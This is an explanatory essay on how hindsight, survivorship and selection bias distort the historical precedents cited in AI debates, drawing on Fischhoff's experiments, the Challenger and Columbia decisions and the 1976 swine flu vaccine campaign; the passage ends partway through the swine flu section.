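# How Hindsight, Survivorship and Selection Distort the Past Technologies Cited in AI Debates

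## What makes a past technology a precedent, and how the choice goes wrong

People who argue about artificial intelligence often reason from older technologies, such as the atomic bomb, the airship, vaccines and the Year 2000 computer bug. A *precedent* is a past technology, event or policy that someone cites as evidence about how a present technology will or should go. Citing precedents is sensible, since much of what we know about how societies cope with new technologies comes from earlier ones. The problem is that most of the technologies that come to mind are famous, usually because they ended very badly or very well, and the people citing them already know how they ended. Psychologists have studied the effects of knowing an outcome since the 1970s, mostly without AI in mind.

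A past technology is a precedent when a writer points to something that happened with it and argues that the same will, or should, happen with AI. A retiring member of the House of Lords, writing for RUSI, a British defence research institute, calls superintelligent AI (AI vastly more capable than humans in every domain) a threat "analogous in scale to that of nuclear war". This comparison conveys how bad things could get, but it is not a precedent because it does not argue from anything that happened with nuclear weapons.

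### Possibility, frequency and mechanism

The least demanding use of a precedent is to show that something can be done. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, draws on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear missiles from 1969. Each side could check the other's compliance by "national technical means", such as satellites, so it relied less on inspectors on the ground. ControlAI concedes that the treaties did not fully succeed in cutting arsenals, but argues that even bitter rivals found a way to cooperate when survival was at stake.

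A case used like this is an *existence proof*, which shows that something is possible but not how often it happens. Selection hardly weakens it. If someone doubts that hostile powers can ever verify an arms agreement, one verified agreement is enough to show that they can, even if the speaker went looking for it. The old case may still not resemble the new one closely enough. Satellites can count missile silos, but we can't learn from Cold War history whether anything can count the computations that produce a powerful AI model.

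Other arguments depend on how often something happened in the past. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, writes that the history of technology is "littered with such apocalyptic warnings". The examples include SATAN, an early internet tool for analysing networks, which people expected to bring fraud and chaos to financial markets, and the Millennium Bug, which they expected to crash aircraft at midnight on 31 December 1999. The argument works only if such warnings usually do not come true. That is a claim about a *base rate*, which is how often an outcome occurs in the whole *reference class*, the group of past cases compared with the new one. The reference class here would be all grave warnings about new technologies, including those that came true. Two warnings that did not come true are very little evidence of the base rate. Pitcher also explains that the Millennium Bug did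 no harm "because we were on top of it", so it is a poor example of a groundless warning, since people acted on it.

A newspaper column about arms control and AI begins with a stricter claim of the same type. In *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Mahmood (2026) writes that past arms control "succeeded only between equals", whereas Washington now wants a two-year lead before it talks to Beijing. This is also a claim about frequency, because "only" implies that arms control between unequal powers has never succeeded.

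Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, uses a past disaster to suggest how AI could fail. Sample (2026), in *AI race 'raises risk of tech Hindenburg disaster'*, reports his warning that AI could have a disaster like that of the *Hindenburg*, the German airship that burned while landing in New Jersey in 1937. In his account, firms desperate for customers release products before they understand the products' capabilities and flaws, something goes terribly wrong, and the public loses confidence in the whole technology. A single case can be enough to suggest such a mechanism, but it cannot show how often the mechanism ends in disaster. The *Graf Zeppelin*, also filled with hydrogen, flew passengers from 1928 to 1937 without any of them dying.

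Selection distorts estimates of frequency most. One sound case is enough to show that something is possible, however the speaker found it. One case can also suggest a mechanism, as long as somebody then checks it against cases that ended differently. But an estimate of frequency depends on the entire reference class, and a handful of cases chosen for their fame can be very unrepresentative of it. Speakers in live debate also mix these uses. They move from "rivals managed it once" to "rivals manage it", and neither they nor their audience notice that the second claim needs far more evidence.

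### Names for the errors

Some of the errors concern which cases an arguer has to draw on. *Survivorship bias* means drawing conclusions from the cases that succeeded or lasted, when the others are no longer visible. A visitor to a museum of working steam engines may decide that Victorian engineers built things to last, overlooking the engines that broke and were scrapped long ago.

Even a careful researcher can make the error of *selecting on the dependent variable*, which means choosing cases because they had the outcome one wants to explain. This leaves no cases without that outcome for comparison. Someone who studies ten collapsed bridges and finds that each had a tight budget has learned little about the effect of budgets until they also look at bridges that stand. Mahmood's rule has the same weakness. A list of successful treaties can refute it, since one success between unequal powers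 would be enough. But even if every successful treaty was between equals, equality may have made no difference, because the failed talks may also have been between equals.

Which cases people remember depends partly on *dread*. In risk research, a hazard has this quality if it feels uncontrollable, catastrophic and involuntary, whatever its death toll. A nuclear power station has it, unlike a household ladder.

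The remaining errors come from knowing how a case ended. *Hindsight bias* is judging an event as more likely or more foreseeable than it was because you know it happened. After the *Hindenburg* fire, for example, it can seem obvious that a hydrogen airship was going to burn. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff coined *creeping determinism* in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) for the tendency to see a reported outcome as having been relatively inevitable, as when a history of the video recorder reads as though VHS had to beat Betamax. *Outcome bias* is judging a decision by its result instead of by what was known at the time. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues describe how people rate the same decision more favourably when it led to success. An engineer who skips a test, for example, looks efficient if the product works and negligent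 if it fails.

A *near miss* is an event that could well have ended in disaster but did not, at least partly by chance. For example, a reactor might lose its cooling pumps and get one of them back minutes before the core would have melted. The plant's record would still show no accident, and a defender of the plant could cite it as proof of safety.

### How far memory can mislead

A little algebra shows how large the error in a base rate can get. Suppose that a share *p* of all technologies ended in disaster, and that people remember a disaster with probability *a* and a quiet case with probability *b*. Out of *N* technologies, memory then holds *Npa* disasters and *N*(1 − *p*)*b* quiet cases. The share of disasters among the remembered cases is

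*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

In an invented example, *p* = 5%, *a* = 80% and *b* = 5%. Among 2,000 technologies, 100 ended in disaster, and people remember 80 of those. The other 1,900 did not, and people remember 95 of them. Disasters therefore make up 80 of the 175 remembered cases, or about 46%. Someone who honestly and accurately counts the cases they remember will conclude that nearly half of all technologies end in disaster, when the true figure is 5%.

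Only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters, because the remembered odds of disaster equal the true odds multiplied by *a*/*b*. Here that is 1 to 19 multiplied by 16, or 16 to 19. A public that remembered 16% of disasters and 1% of quiet cases would also arrive at 46%. If people forget both kinds of case equally, *a* equals *b* and the formula returns the true rate, *p*. With the ratio held at 16, a true rate of 1% looks like 14%, and a true rate of 20% looks like 80%.

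A longer list does not help either. Someone who recalls twice as many technologies in the same way will still find about 46% disasters, and will be more confident in that figure. The solution is to draw cases by a stated rule from a full list, called a *sampling frame*, so that fame does not influence which cases are included.

"Disaster" in the formula can stand for any outcome that makes a case memorable, including a groundless alarm. If a collection admits only groundless alarms, *b* is zero and their share of the collection is 100%, whether the true rate is 95% or 10%. Two people can therefore count correctly and still infer opposite base rates from the same history, if one has read only about disasters and the other only about groundless alarms.

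The formula takes each case's outcome as given and covers only which cases people recall. It leaves out how knowing the outcome affects their judgement of a case, which is the subject of Fischhoff's experiments.

### The Gurkha war and its four endings

Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know about. One passage described the war that began in November 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. There were only about 12,000 Gurkhas, but they fought bravely on ground that suited their raids. The older British commanders knew only war on the plains, and their officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". The possible endings were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one.

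One group of students read the passage alone. Four other groups each read it with an extra sentence that presented a different ending as the real one. The British had won, so three of these four groups received a false ending. Based on the passage, everyone then estimated the probability of all four endings. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told new participants an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. In a third, participants guessed the answers of other students who had not known the ending.

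The table gives the mean probability, in per cent, that participants assigned to each ending of the Gurkha war. Each "told" column gives the answers of participants who were told this ending was the true one.

| Ending | Own estimate: not told | Own estimate: told | Ignoring the ending: not told | Ignoring the ending: told | Guessing for others: not told | Guessing for others: told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
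| British victory | 33.8 | 57.2 | 29.4 | 29.8 | 26.4 | 39.4 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3 | 38.4 | 23.5 | 21.7 | 24.5 | 42.6 |
| Stalemate, no settlement | 32.3 | 48.0 | 34.7 | 31.9 | 29.5 | 26.6 |
| Stalemate with settlement | 12.3 | 27.0 | 12.4 | 21.2 | 19.5 | 26.2 |

In the first experiment, people rated every ending as more likely when told it had happened, even if it was false. Fischhoff ran the same design with a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases. All 24 comparisons showed a rise, ranging from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaging 10.8. The less likely an ending had seemed beforehand, the more a report of it raised people's estimates. Still, only 2.1% of those who heard an ending called it certain, so "inevitable" is too strong a word for what most of them believed.

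The reported ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students told of a British victory rated the relevance of the officers' hard-won caution at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, against 4.11 among those told of a Gurkha victory and 4.28 among those told no outcome. The same effect appears in accident inquiries, where one memo out of hundreds becomes the warning that everybody missed. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote of Pearl Harbor that after the event a signal "is always crystal clear".

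Some of this revision may be reasonable, because outcomes carry information. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Two of the first four draws are red and two are blue, so the estimated probability of blue on the next draw is 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, the estimate should go up. Someone who began by treating every mix as equally likely would raise it to four in seven, about 57%. Similarly, a student who reads that the Gurkhas won may have learned something about mountain warfare.

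That defence does not cover the second and third experiments, which asked participants to say what people who had not been told the ending would think. Fischhoff could compare their answers with those of people who really had not been told. Participants who tried to ignore the reported ending still rated it as more likely in 13 of 16 comparisons, by 9.2 points on average. Those who guessed for others did so in 14 of 16, by 8.7 points on average. This finding bears most directly on precedents, because a critic who writes that the engineers of some past disaster should have seen it coming is guessing what uninformed people could see while knowing the ending.

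The evidence is weakest for the famous vignette about the Gurkha war. When participants tried to ignore the ending they had been given, the effect nearly disappeared. Estimated probabilities rose for two of the four endings and fell for the other two, with an average rise of about one point. Fischhoff saw no explanation other than sampling error, which is plausible with groups of 15 to 20 people, but groups that small are also a good reason to repeat the experiment.

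### Whether the effect holds up

Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, closely repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and clearly found the bias. The average effect was 0.60 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call medium-sized. In another study, of 608 people, they repeated an experiment from Slovic and Fischhoff's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977) and found an effect of 0.40.

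In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025) then ran the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil, using a plan registered in advance, and found no significant difference between those who knew the ending and those who did not. The pooled effect across all comparisons was 0.12. The printed interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is oddly lopsided for such an estimate and may be a misprint, so it is hard to say whether the data exclude an effect of zero. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two results, because 431 people, even divided among five groups, would usually be enough to reveal an effect of 0.60. Something about the population, the translation or the procedure probably matters, but nobody has yet shown what.

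An online atlas of replications kept by FORRT, a network that promotes open research, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study, one successful and two failed. In the second failed attempt, Pinto (2024) added a question about depressive symptoms, as in the Brazilian study, and reported the result in nearly the same words. The two may well rest on the same data, which would leave one success and one failure.

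Other work suggests that the bias is real but easier to correct than the early experiments implied. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who already knew an outcome first rated its likelihood at 58.85%, then lowered that to 49.22% when asked what they would have estimated beforehand. That drop is about the usual size of the bias, so these participants, unlike Fischhoff's, could largely undo it when asked. Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage (2003), in *Hindsight bias*, cite a 1991 meta-analysis in which people with more experience of a task showed less of the bias. If that finding carries over, a reactor engineer's account of a reactor accident deserves somewhat more trust than a columnist's, at least with respect to hindsight bias.

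Hartmut Blank, a specialist in hindsight bias, has visibly changed position on how general it is. *Hindsight Bias* (Blank, Musch and Pohl, 2007) called the effect ubiquitous and hard to avoid. In 2026, Blank and five other colleagues tested whether scientists who register their predictions in advance are less likely to find their own results unsurprising afterwards. Among 351 people presenting posters at conferences, registration made no difference (a correlation of −0.01). Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* quotes their conclusion that the generality of hindsight bias "has been overestimated".

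Fischhoff makes a more limited claim in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025). He writes that later studies have found the bias in a wide variety of settings, inside and outside the laboratory, and that other disciplines have linked it to problems in medical diagnosis, patent disputes and safety engineering. He adds that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might reduce it.

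Knowing an outcome can make it seem likelier than it was, by about ten points in the original experiments and by almost nothing in Brazil. That is enough to justify suspicion of any history written with knowledge of the outcome, but not enough to show that a particular history is distorted. A critic who dismisses an account as hindsight still has to find what people wrote or estimated before the outcome and show that the account departs from it. It also helps to specify which kind of hindsight bias the critic means. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* distinguishes misremembering one's own forecast from feeling that an event was bound to happen and from feeling that one could have foreseen it, and notes that each can occur without the others. For example, a historian may believe that a disaster was bound to happen and still think that nobody at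 the time could have known.

The selection formula needs none of these experiments. It holds wherever people remember one kind of ending more readily than another.

The cases that follow, from the Challenger launch to the technologies that nobody built, were also selected by outcome, because each is here for showing one bias clearly. They can show how a bias works but not how common it is.

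## The Challenger launch decision and the two ways of telling an accident

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Each booster was built from stacked segments, and a pair of thin, rubber-like O-rings sealed each joint between them. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had warned that the rings might not seal in the cold and had asked NASA, the American space agency, to wait. The case is an obvious precedent for the argument that managers under pressure overrule engineers who know better.

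### The night before the launch

On 27 January, crosswinds forced NASA to postpone the launch until 9.38 the next morning. At 2 pm, the managers in charge heard that temperatures at the Florida launch site would stay in the low twenties Fahrenheit (about −5°C) for some 11 hours. They discussed the water drains, the fire-suppression system and the emergency eye washes, but nobody mentioned the O-rings.

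In Utah, Thiokol's Robert Ebeling heard the forecast and called the seal engineers together. They were thinking of a launch in January 1985, after several freezing nights. The rings on that flight had been at about 53°F (12°C), colder than on any other, and hot gas had leaked past the first ring in two joints, which engineers call *blow-by*. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, said the soot it left was as black as coal. He told the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, that sealing a joint with a cold ring was like shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

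At 8.45 that evening, a conference call began between Thiokol in Utah, the launch site in Florida and the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters for NASA. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, objected that Thiokol was writing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights under the old ones. He asked whether he was supposed to wait until April.

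Thiokol's team asked for five minutes in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued again for delay. Then Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the decision by themselves, and at about eleven o'clock Thiokol recommended the launch. Four senior NASA officials, including the launch director, later testified that they had not known of the objection.

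### Seven flights, then twenty-three

NASA had recovered and inspected the boosters from 23 of the 24 earlier flights. On seven of these, hot gas had damaged or got past O-rings in the joints between booster segments. The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) analysed the record in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*. Cherry's *Challenger* reprints their introduction with its two plots of damage against temperature.

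One plot shows only the seven flights with damaged O-rings. The coldest, at 53°F, had three damaged rings, and the warmest, at 75°F, had two. The five in between had one each. The points form a shallow U, which shows no clear trend with temperature.

The other plot adds the 16 flights that came back undamaged. All of them took off with their joints above 65°F (18°C).

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage | Share with damage |
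|---|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| Above 65°F | 3 | 16 | 16% |

All four flights below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer flights. Counting only the damaged flights hides this difference, because four cold and three warm looks like an even split. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be 7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20, or 1 in 253. This somewhat exaggerates the evidence, because an analyst chooses the 65°F dividing line after seeing which flights were damaged. But Dalal and colleagues used all the temperatures, without a dividing line, and still found strong evidence of an effect.

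The seven-flight plot is a textbook case of selecting on the dependent variable. According to the Rogers Commission, people left out the undamaged flights because they thought those flights provided no information about the effect of temperature. The mistake is easy to make because an engineer studying damage naturally pulls the files on damaged flights.

### Why 31°F was a guess

Dalal and colleagues put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more for a launch at the forecast temperature of 31°F (−1°C). Waiting until the joints reached 60°F (16°C) would have cut it to about 2%. The comparison between the two temperatures is more reliable than the 13% estimate, which extrapolates from flights at least 22°F warmer than the forecast.

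The usual way to extend such data is logistic regression. It assumes that the logarithm of the odds of damage changes in a straight line with temperature:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bT*,

where *p* is the probability that a flight comes back with any damage and *T* is the joint temperature. Fitted to the 23 flights, *b* is about −0.23, so each degree of cooling multiplies the odds of damage by about 1.26. The standard error is about 0.11, however, which puts the 95% range for *b* between roughly −0.02 and −0.44. Between 53°F and 31°F, the odds of damage could therefore rise by a factor of 1.6 or by a factor of more than 17,000. The flights are good evidence that cold did harm and very poor evidence of how much harm it would do at freezing point.

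No joint had failed catastrophically on any of the 23 flights, so judging the danger also required an estimate of how often a damaged seal leads to a fatal leak. Laboratory tests did not settle the question either. When Thompson squeezed a ring between two plates and then moved them slightly apart, the ring lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F. But the seals held in four test firings on the ground at 47–50°F, and Mulloy could cite two tests with cold gas in which a ring had sealed at 30°F.

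If the true risk was close to 13%, launching was indefensible, even though the joints had about a seven in eight chance of holding. If they had held, *Challenger* would probably have come home, and the teleconference would have been one more argument among engineers before a safe flight. Treating the accident as bound to happen that morning is an example of what Fischhoff called creeping determinism.

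### Rule-breakers or rule-followers

The terms *first story* and *second story* come from research on medical accidents. *A Tale of Two Stories* (Cook, Woods and Miller, 1998) uses "first story" for the quick account of a well-known accident, which says that someone was careless or missed an obvious sign and stops at human error. The second story, which takes longer to find, covers the weaknesses in the wider system, how people had adapted to them, and why their actions made sense at the time.

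In the first story of *Challenger*, which draws on the findings of the Rogers Commission, managers under pressure bent the rules and seven people died. In July 1985, after a ring in a booster's nozzle joint had burned through, Mulloy imposed a *launch constraint*, a formal block on flying until someone dealt with the problem. He then waived it for every flight, including *Challenger*'s. Managers at Marshall tended to keep serious problems to themselves. Thiokol's managers reversed their position against the views of their own engineers, which the Commission said they did "to accommodate a major customer".

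The Commission's own account was broader, with chapters on NASA's weak safety organisation and its overambitious flight schedule. It also noted that the formal review before *Challenger*'s launch had followed the prescribed steps.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the case for years and wrote *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In a 2006 chapter in *NASA Cultures*, she credits the Commission with going well beyond the usual search for individual mistakes, but argues that it still traced the failure to particular managers. In her account, the managers and engineers had mostly followed the rules, and this helped reassure them.

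Vaughan's central idea is the *normalization of deviance*. A group accepts a departure from the design, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the standard by which they judge the next one. The joint design allowed no erosion of the rings. In 1981 the second shuttle flight came back with a ring eroded by 0.053 inches. The engineers blamed holes in the putty that shielded the ring, and tests showed that a ring could lose more than twice as much material and still seal. Later erosion mostly fell within that margin, so it looked like what they expected. Several clean flights would follow a damaged one, which suggested the latest fix had worked. When the cold launch of January 1985 produced the worst blow-by yet in one of these joints, the engineers reasoned that such weather was very unlikely to return. That August, Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that the seals were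 a critical problem but that it was safe to keep flying.

Vaughan argues that two other conditions kept this going. Tight budgets and schedules had produced a "culture of production", in which a nagging problem could not stop the flights. The other condition was what she calls "structural secrecy". Reports got shorter as they moved up the hierarchy, so senior officials saw the conclusion without the doubts. But NASA did ground the shuttle for faults it recognised as dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its managers would launch whatever the risk.

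Waivers were also less unusual than they sound. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) describes a related procedure for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA policy forbade flying with such parts, so each one needed a waiver and a written rationale. The auditors found that the rationales were used to justify the existing design, with little effort to remove the weakness.

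### Rebuilding the decision step by step

Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it, so an investigator needs a procedure as well as good intentions. In *The New Look at Error, Safety, and Failure*, Woods and Cook (1999) start from the label "human error" and ask what lies behind it. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has turned much the same approach into a guide for accident investigators. Applied to *Challenger*, the approach has three steps.

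The investigator begins by working out what each person knew, and when, preferably from documents written before the outcome. That evening Lund had ring temperatures for only two flights, one at 53°F and one at 75°F, and blow-by had occurred on both. Mulloy had the cold-gas tests and believed that the second ring would seal if the first did not. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, did not know about the dispute. Of two Marshall managers on an earlier call at 5.45, one thought Thiokol was recommending a delay and the other thought it was only raising questions.

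The next step is to find the goals that competed with safety. A 53°F limit would have applied to later launches too, and Mulloy thought it might ground the shuttle until spring. Thiokol depended on NASA's business. Even Boisjoly had warned in a July 1985 memo that the company could lose the contract as well as a flight if it did not solve the seal problem.

Finally, the investigator asks why the action seemed reasonable to the person who took it. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That night, although no one announced a change, Lund and the other managers tried to prove that the booster would fail. They could not, so they agreed to launch. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that such a proof was impossible. Five of the seals held the next morning, so a proof that they would all fail would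 have been wrong.

The participants asked whether the seals would fail, but they needed to ask how likely failure was and how much risk they would accept. Explaining the decision only as Lund giving in to the customer leaves this out.

### Whether a better chart would have helped

Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, blames the engineers' charts. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he complains that none of the 13 charts Thiokol prepared for the teleconference plotted damage against temperature. He claims that a simple scatterplot of all the flights would have made the danger so plain that "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger".

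Boisjoly and three co-authors reject this in the Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation*, arguing that the engineers could not have drawn the scatterplot. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures and other data in September 1985 and received none of it. Air temperatures would not have been enough, because a ring that has sat through several cold nights can be much colder than the air. In January 1985 the air was at about 66°F and the rings at 53°F. Tufte's chart mixes air and ring temperatures. It also shows damage to the rings, mainly erosion, whereas the engineers feared that a ring would not seal at all.

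Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but Tufte agrees with him on the main fact, that the charts lacked 92% of the flight temperatures. Tufte treats this as a failure of reasoning, while Boisjoly and colleagues treat it as a failure to obtain the data. Their explanation is more convincing for that night. But they concede that the engineers would not have thought of making a full scatterplot even with the numbers, so Tufte is right that nobody was thinking of the undamaged flights as evidence.

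Their reply also complicates the textbook version of the story. Dalal and colleagues write that the seven-flight data set played an important part in the teleconference. If Boisjoly is right, the participants had temperatures for only two of those flights, both of which stood out because they had gone wrong. Someone on the call objected that blow-by had happened in warm weather too. Boisjoly answered that the soot from the cold flight was much blacker and covered far more of the joint. This was a good argument, but when NASA asked for numbers to support it, he had none to add.

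### Whether the second story excuses too much

The second story can seem to leave nobody to blame, since every action made sense to the person who took it, and the *Challenger* record gives its critics plenty of material. In a memo of 31 July 1985, Boisjoly warned Lund of "loss of human life" if the nozzle joint's failure recurred in a joint between segments. NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to the programme's managers, who did not know that this one existed. About a quarter of an hour after the teleconference, Mulloy spoke to Aldrich by telephone about the weather where ships were to recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. A general on the Commission said that if he had argued for two hours over whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least tell the pilot.

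Mulloy argued that the question belonged at his level and that the launch broke no written criterion. The second story does not oblige readers to accept this defence. Investigators can explain why a person kept quiet and still conclude that he had a duty to speak. They can keep hindsight out of that verdict by asking whether they would reach it if the shuttle had landed safely. Mulloy's silence towards Aldrich would look just as wrong after a safe landing. Lund is much harder to condemn for failing to foresee the explosion, because that criticism depends on knowing that it happened.

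### Foam, and whether NASA had learned

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle *Columbia* 82 seconds after launch and hit its left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth 16 days later, killing another seven people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found a history much like that of the O-rings. The design requirements did not allow foam to strike the shuttle, but foam had come off since the earliest flights, and NASA came to treat the damage as routine maintenance. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers classified it as less serious than earlier losses of the same kind, and the flights continued.

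After the strike on *Columbia*, engineers asked for pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. Managers told them to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures, which would have been hard to do without seeing the damage. As with *Challenger*, the engineers had to prove danger, a reversal of the normal requirement to prove safety. The analysis that reassured the managers came from a computer model called Crater. Contractors had applied it to an impact 400 times outside the limits of its validation, a much larger extrapolation than the one from 53°F to 31°F for *Challenger*.

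But the Board found no trail of worried memos about foam like the one Thiokol's engineers had left. It also rejected Feynman's comparison of shuttle flights to Russian roulette, because someone who plays Russian roulette knows that the next shot may kill, and most people at NASA had not seen the risk that way.

This supports Vaughan's theory less than it seems to, because she largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents, so it is not independent support. Her theory also has the same weakness as the seven-flight plot, because both cases are accidents. So does the research by Barry Turner that the Board cites, which studied 85 disasters and found that people had ignored or misread warning signs before each one. Anomalies occurred on every shuttle flight, and NASA's reviews accepted many that never hurt anyone. To know how dangerous it is to accept an anomaly, one would have to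 count those cases as well.

NASA had never fully acted on the second story before it lost *Columbia*, so that accident did not really test whether the story helps an organisation to learn. After *Challenger*, the agency created a central safety office but did not give it the direct authority that the Commission had recommended, and later budget cuts reduced the safety staff again. Vaughan's book had been out for seven years when *Columbia* was lost, yet she reports that many at NASA still saw no parallel between the accidents. After the Board told NASA to change its culture, the agency invited bids for the work on 16 December 2003 and at first gave bidders until 6 January.

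The shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011, without another loss. Even at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about two in three. The best evidence that the second story is useful is therefore more limited. It directs attention to things an organisation can change, such as who has to prove what, and that dismissing a manager leaves unchanged.

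### Citing Challenger in an argument about AI

The *Challenger* launch shows that a capable organisation can hear a specific warning from its own engineers in the evening and still launch the next morning. It also suggests that years of small exceptions and a shift in the burden of proof can lead to such a decision. But a single case cannot show how often AI companies will overrule their safety staff.

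The details of the case are more useful to an AI developer than its moral. Before a release, the company can decide whether its safety team must show that the model is dangerous or its developers must show that it is safe. When the model misbehaves in some tests, reviewers can compare the conditions in those tests with the conditions in the ones it passed. Mulloy had a point that the night before a launch is a bad time to invent a limit, which is a good reason to set release limits months earlier, when less depends on the date.

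A writer who uses *Challenger* to warn about reckless executives has chosen the first story and needs to defend it against Vaughan's evidence. If Vaughan is right, the more worrying comparison is with a company whose careful staff follow procedures but have gradually stopped noticing how much those procedures have changed.

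## Swine flu vaccine, Operation Warp Speed and judging a gamble by its result

A bad decision can turn out well and a sensible one badly. In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole country against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and the people who remember the campaign mostly call it a fiasco. In 2020 the US programme Operation Warp Speed paid for several Covid-19 vaccines before anyone knew which would work, and advocates of fast public investment now cite it as a model, including for AI. In both years officials committed large sums before they could know the outcome, and their reputations have depended heavily on what happened next.

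### Fort Dix and the decision to vaccinate everyone

In early 1976 a recruit with swine flu at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, refused hospital treatment, went on an overnight hike and died. Tests found 13 cases at the camp, and blood samples suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus. It resembled the one blamed for the 1918–19 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans, and people under 50 had no specific immunity to it. But by March, investigators had found no spread between people outside the camp.

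*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of the next administration's health secretary, uses files and interviews to reconstruct what followed. On 10 March the government's vaccine advisers met at the Center for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not argue over these numbers at the meeting. They were also short of time. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the year's ordinary supply. If farmers slaughtered the roosters, as they usually did at that point, production could not restart for months.

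David Sencer, the CDC's director, set out four options in a memo. The government could do nothing, or it could have enough vaccine made for everyone and leave most people to get it through their usual doctors. It could also run a public vaccination programme, with or without private doctors. Sencer recommended the programme with private doctors, at an estimated cost of $134 million, including $100 million for vaccine. The goal was to immunise 213 million people in three months.

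President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March. "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution," he later told Neustadt and Fineberg. Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people by 16 December, when officials suspended it because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. Early estimates of the risk were about 1 in 105,000 for the syndrome and 1 in 2 million for death, or roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million people. Only one person that autumn, in Missouri, caught swine flu without direct contact with pigs.

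### The bet in numbers

Reuel Stallones, an epidemiologist among the advisers, explained their logic with a four-cell table that covered each combination of pandemic or no pandemic and programme or no programme. They reasoned that public health would suffer avoidable harm in only one cell, a pandemic without a programme, so the country should have a programme. This reasoning leaves out probabilities and treats an unnecessary campaign as harmless.

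Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) published better estimates in a medical journal on 30 September, the day before vaccination began. They polled experts on the likelihood of an epidemic and worked through a case in which the probability was 10%. They estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if nobody tried to prevent it. They assumed the vaccine would cost 50 cents a person to buy and another 50 cents to give. For 200 million people, that comes to about $100 million to buy it and $100 million to give it.

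The table below uses these figures and two invented assumptions: that vaccinating everyone before the flu season would prevent half of the $6 billion loss, and that storing the vaccine until a second outbreak would prevent only a third. Costs are in millions of dollars.

| Choice | No pandemic (90%) | Pandemic (10%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 6,000 | 600 |
| Make vaccine, store it, give it after a second outbreak | 100 | 4,200 | 510 |
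| Make vaccine and give it at once | 200 | 3,200 | 500 |

The average cost of vaccinating at once, with each result weighted by its probability, is 0.9 × $200 million + 0.1 × $3,200 million = $500 million, which is $100 million less than the average cost of doing nothing. Nine times out of ten, no pandemic follows and the government has spent $200 million for no benefit. The choice is equally sound whether or not a pandemic follows, because officials have to make it before they know.

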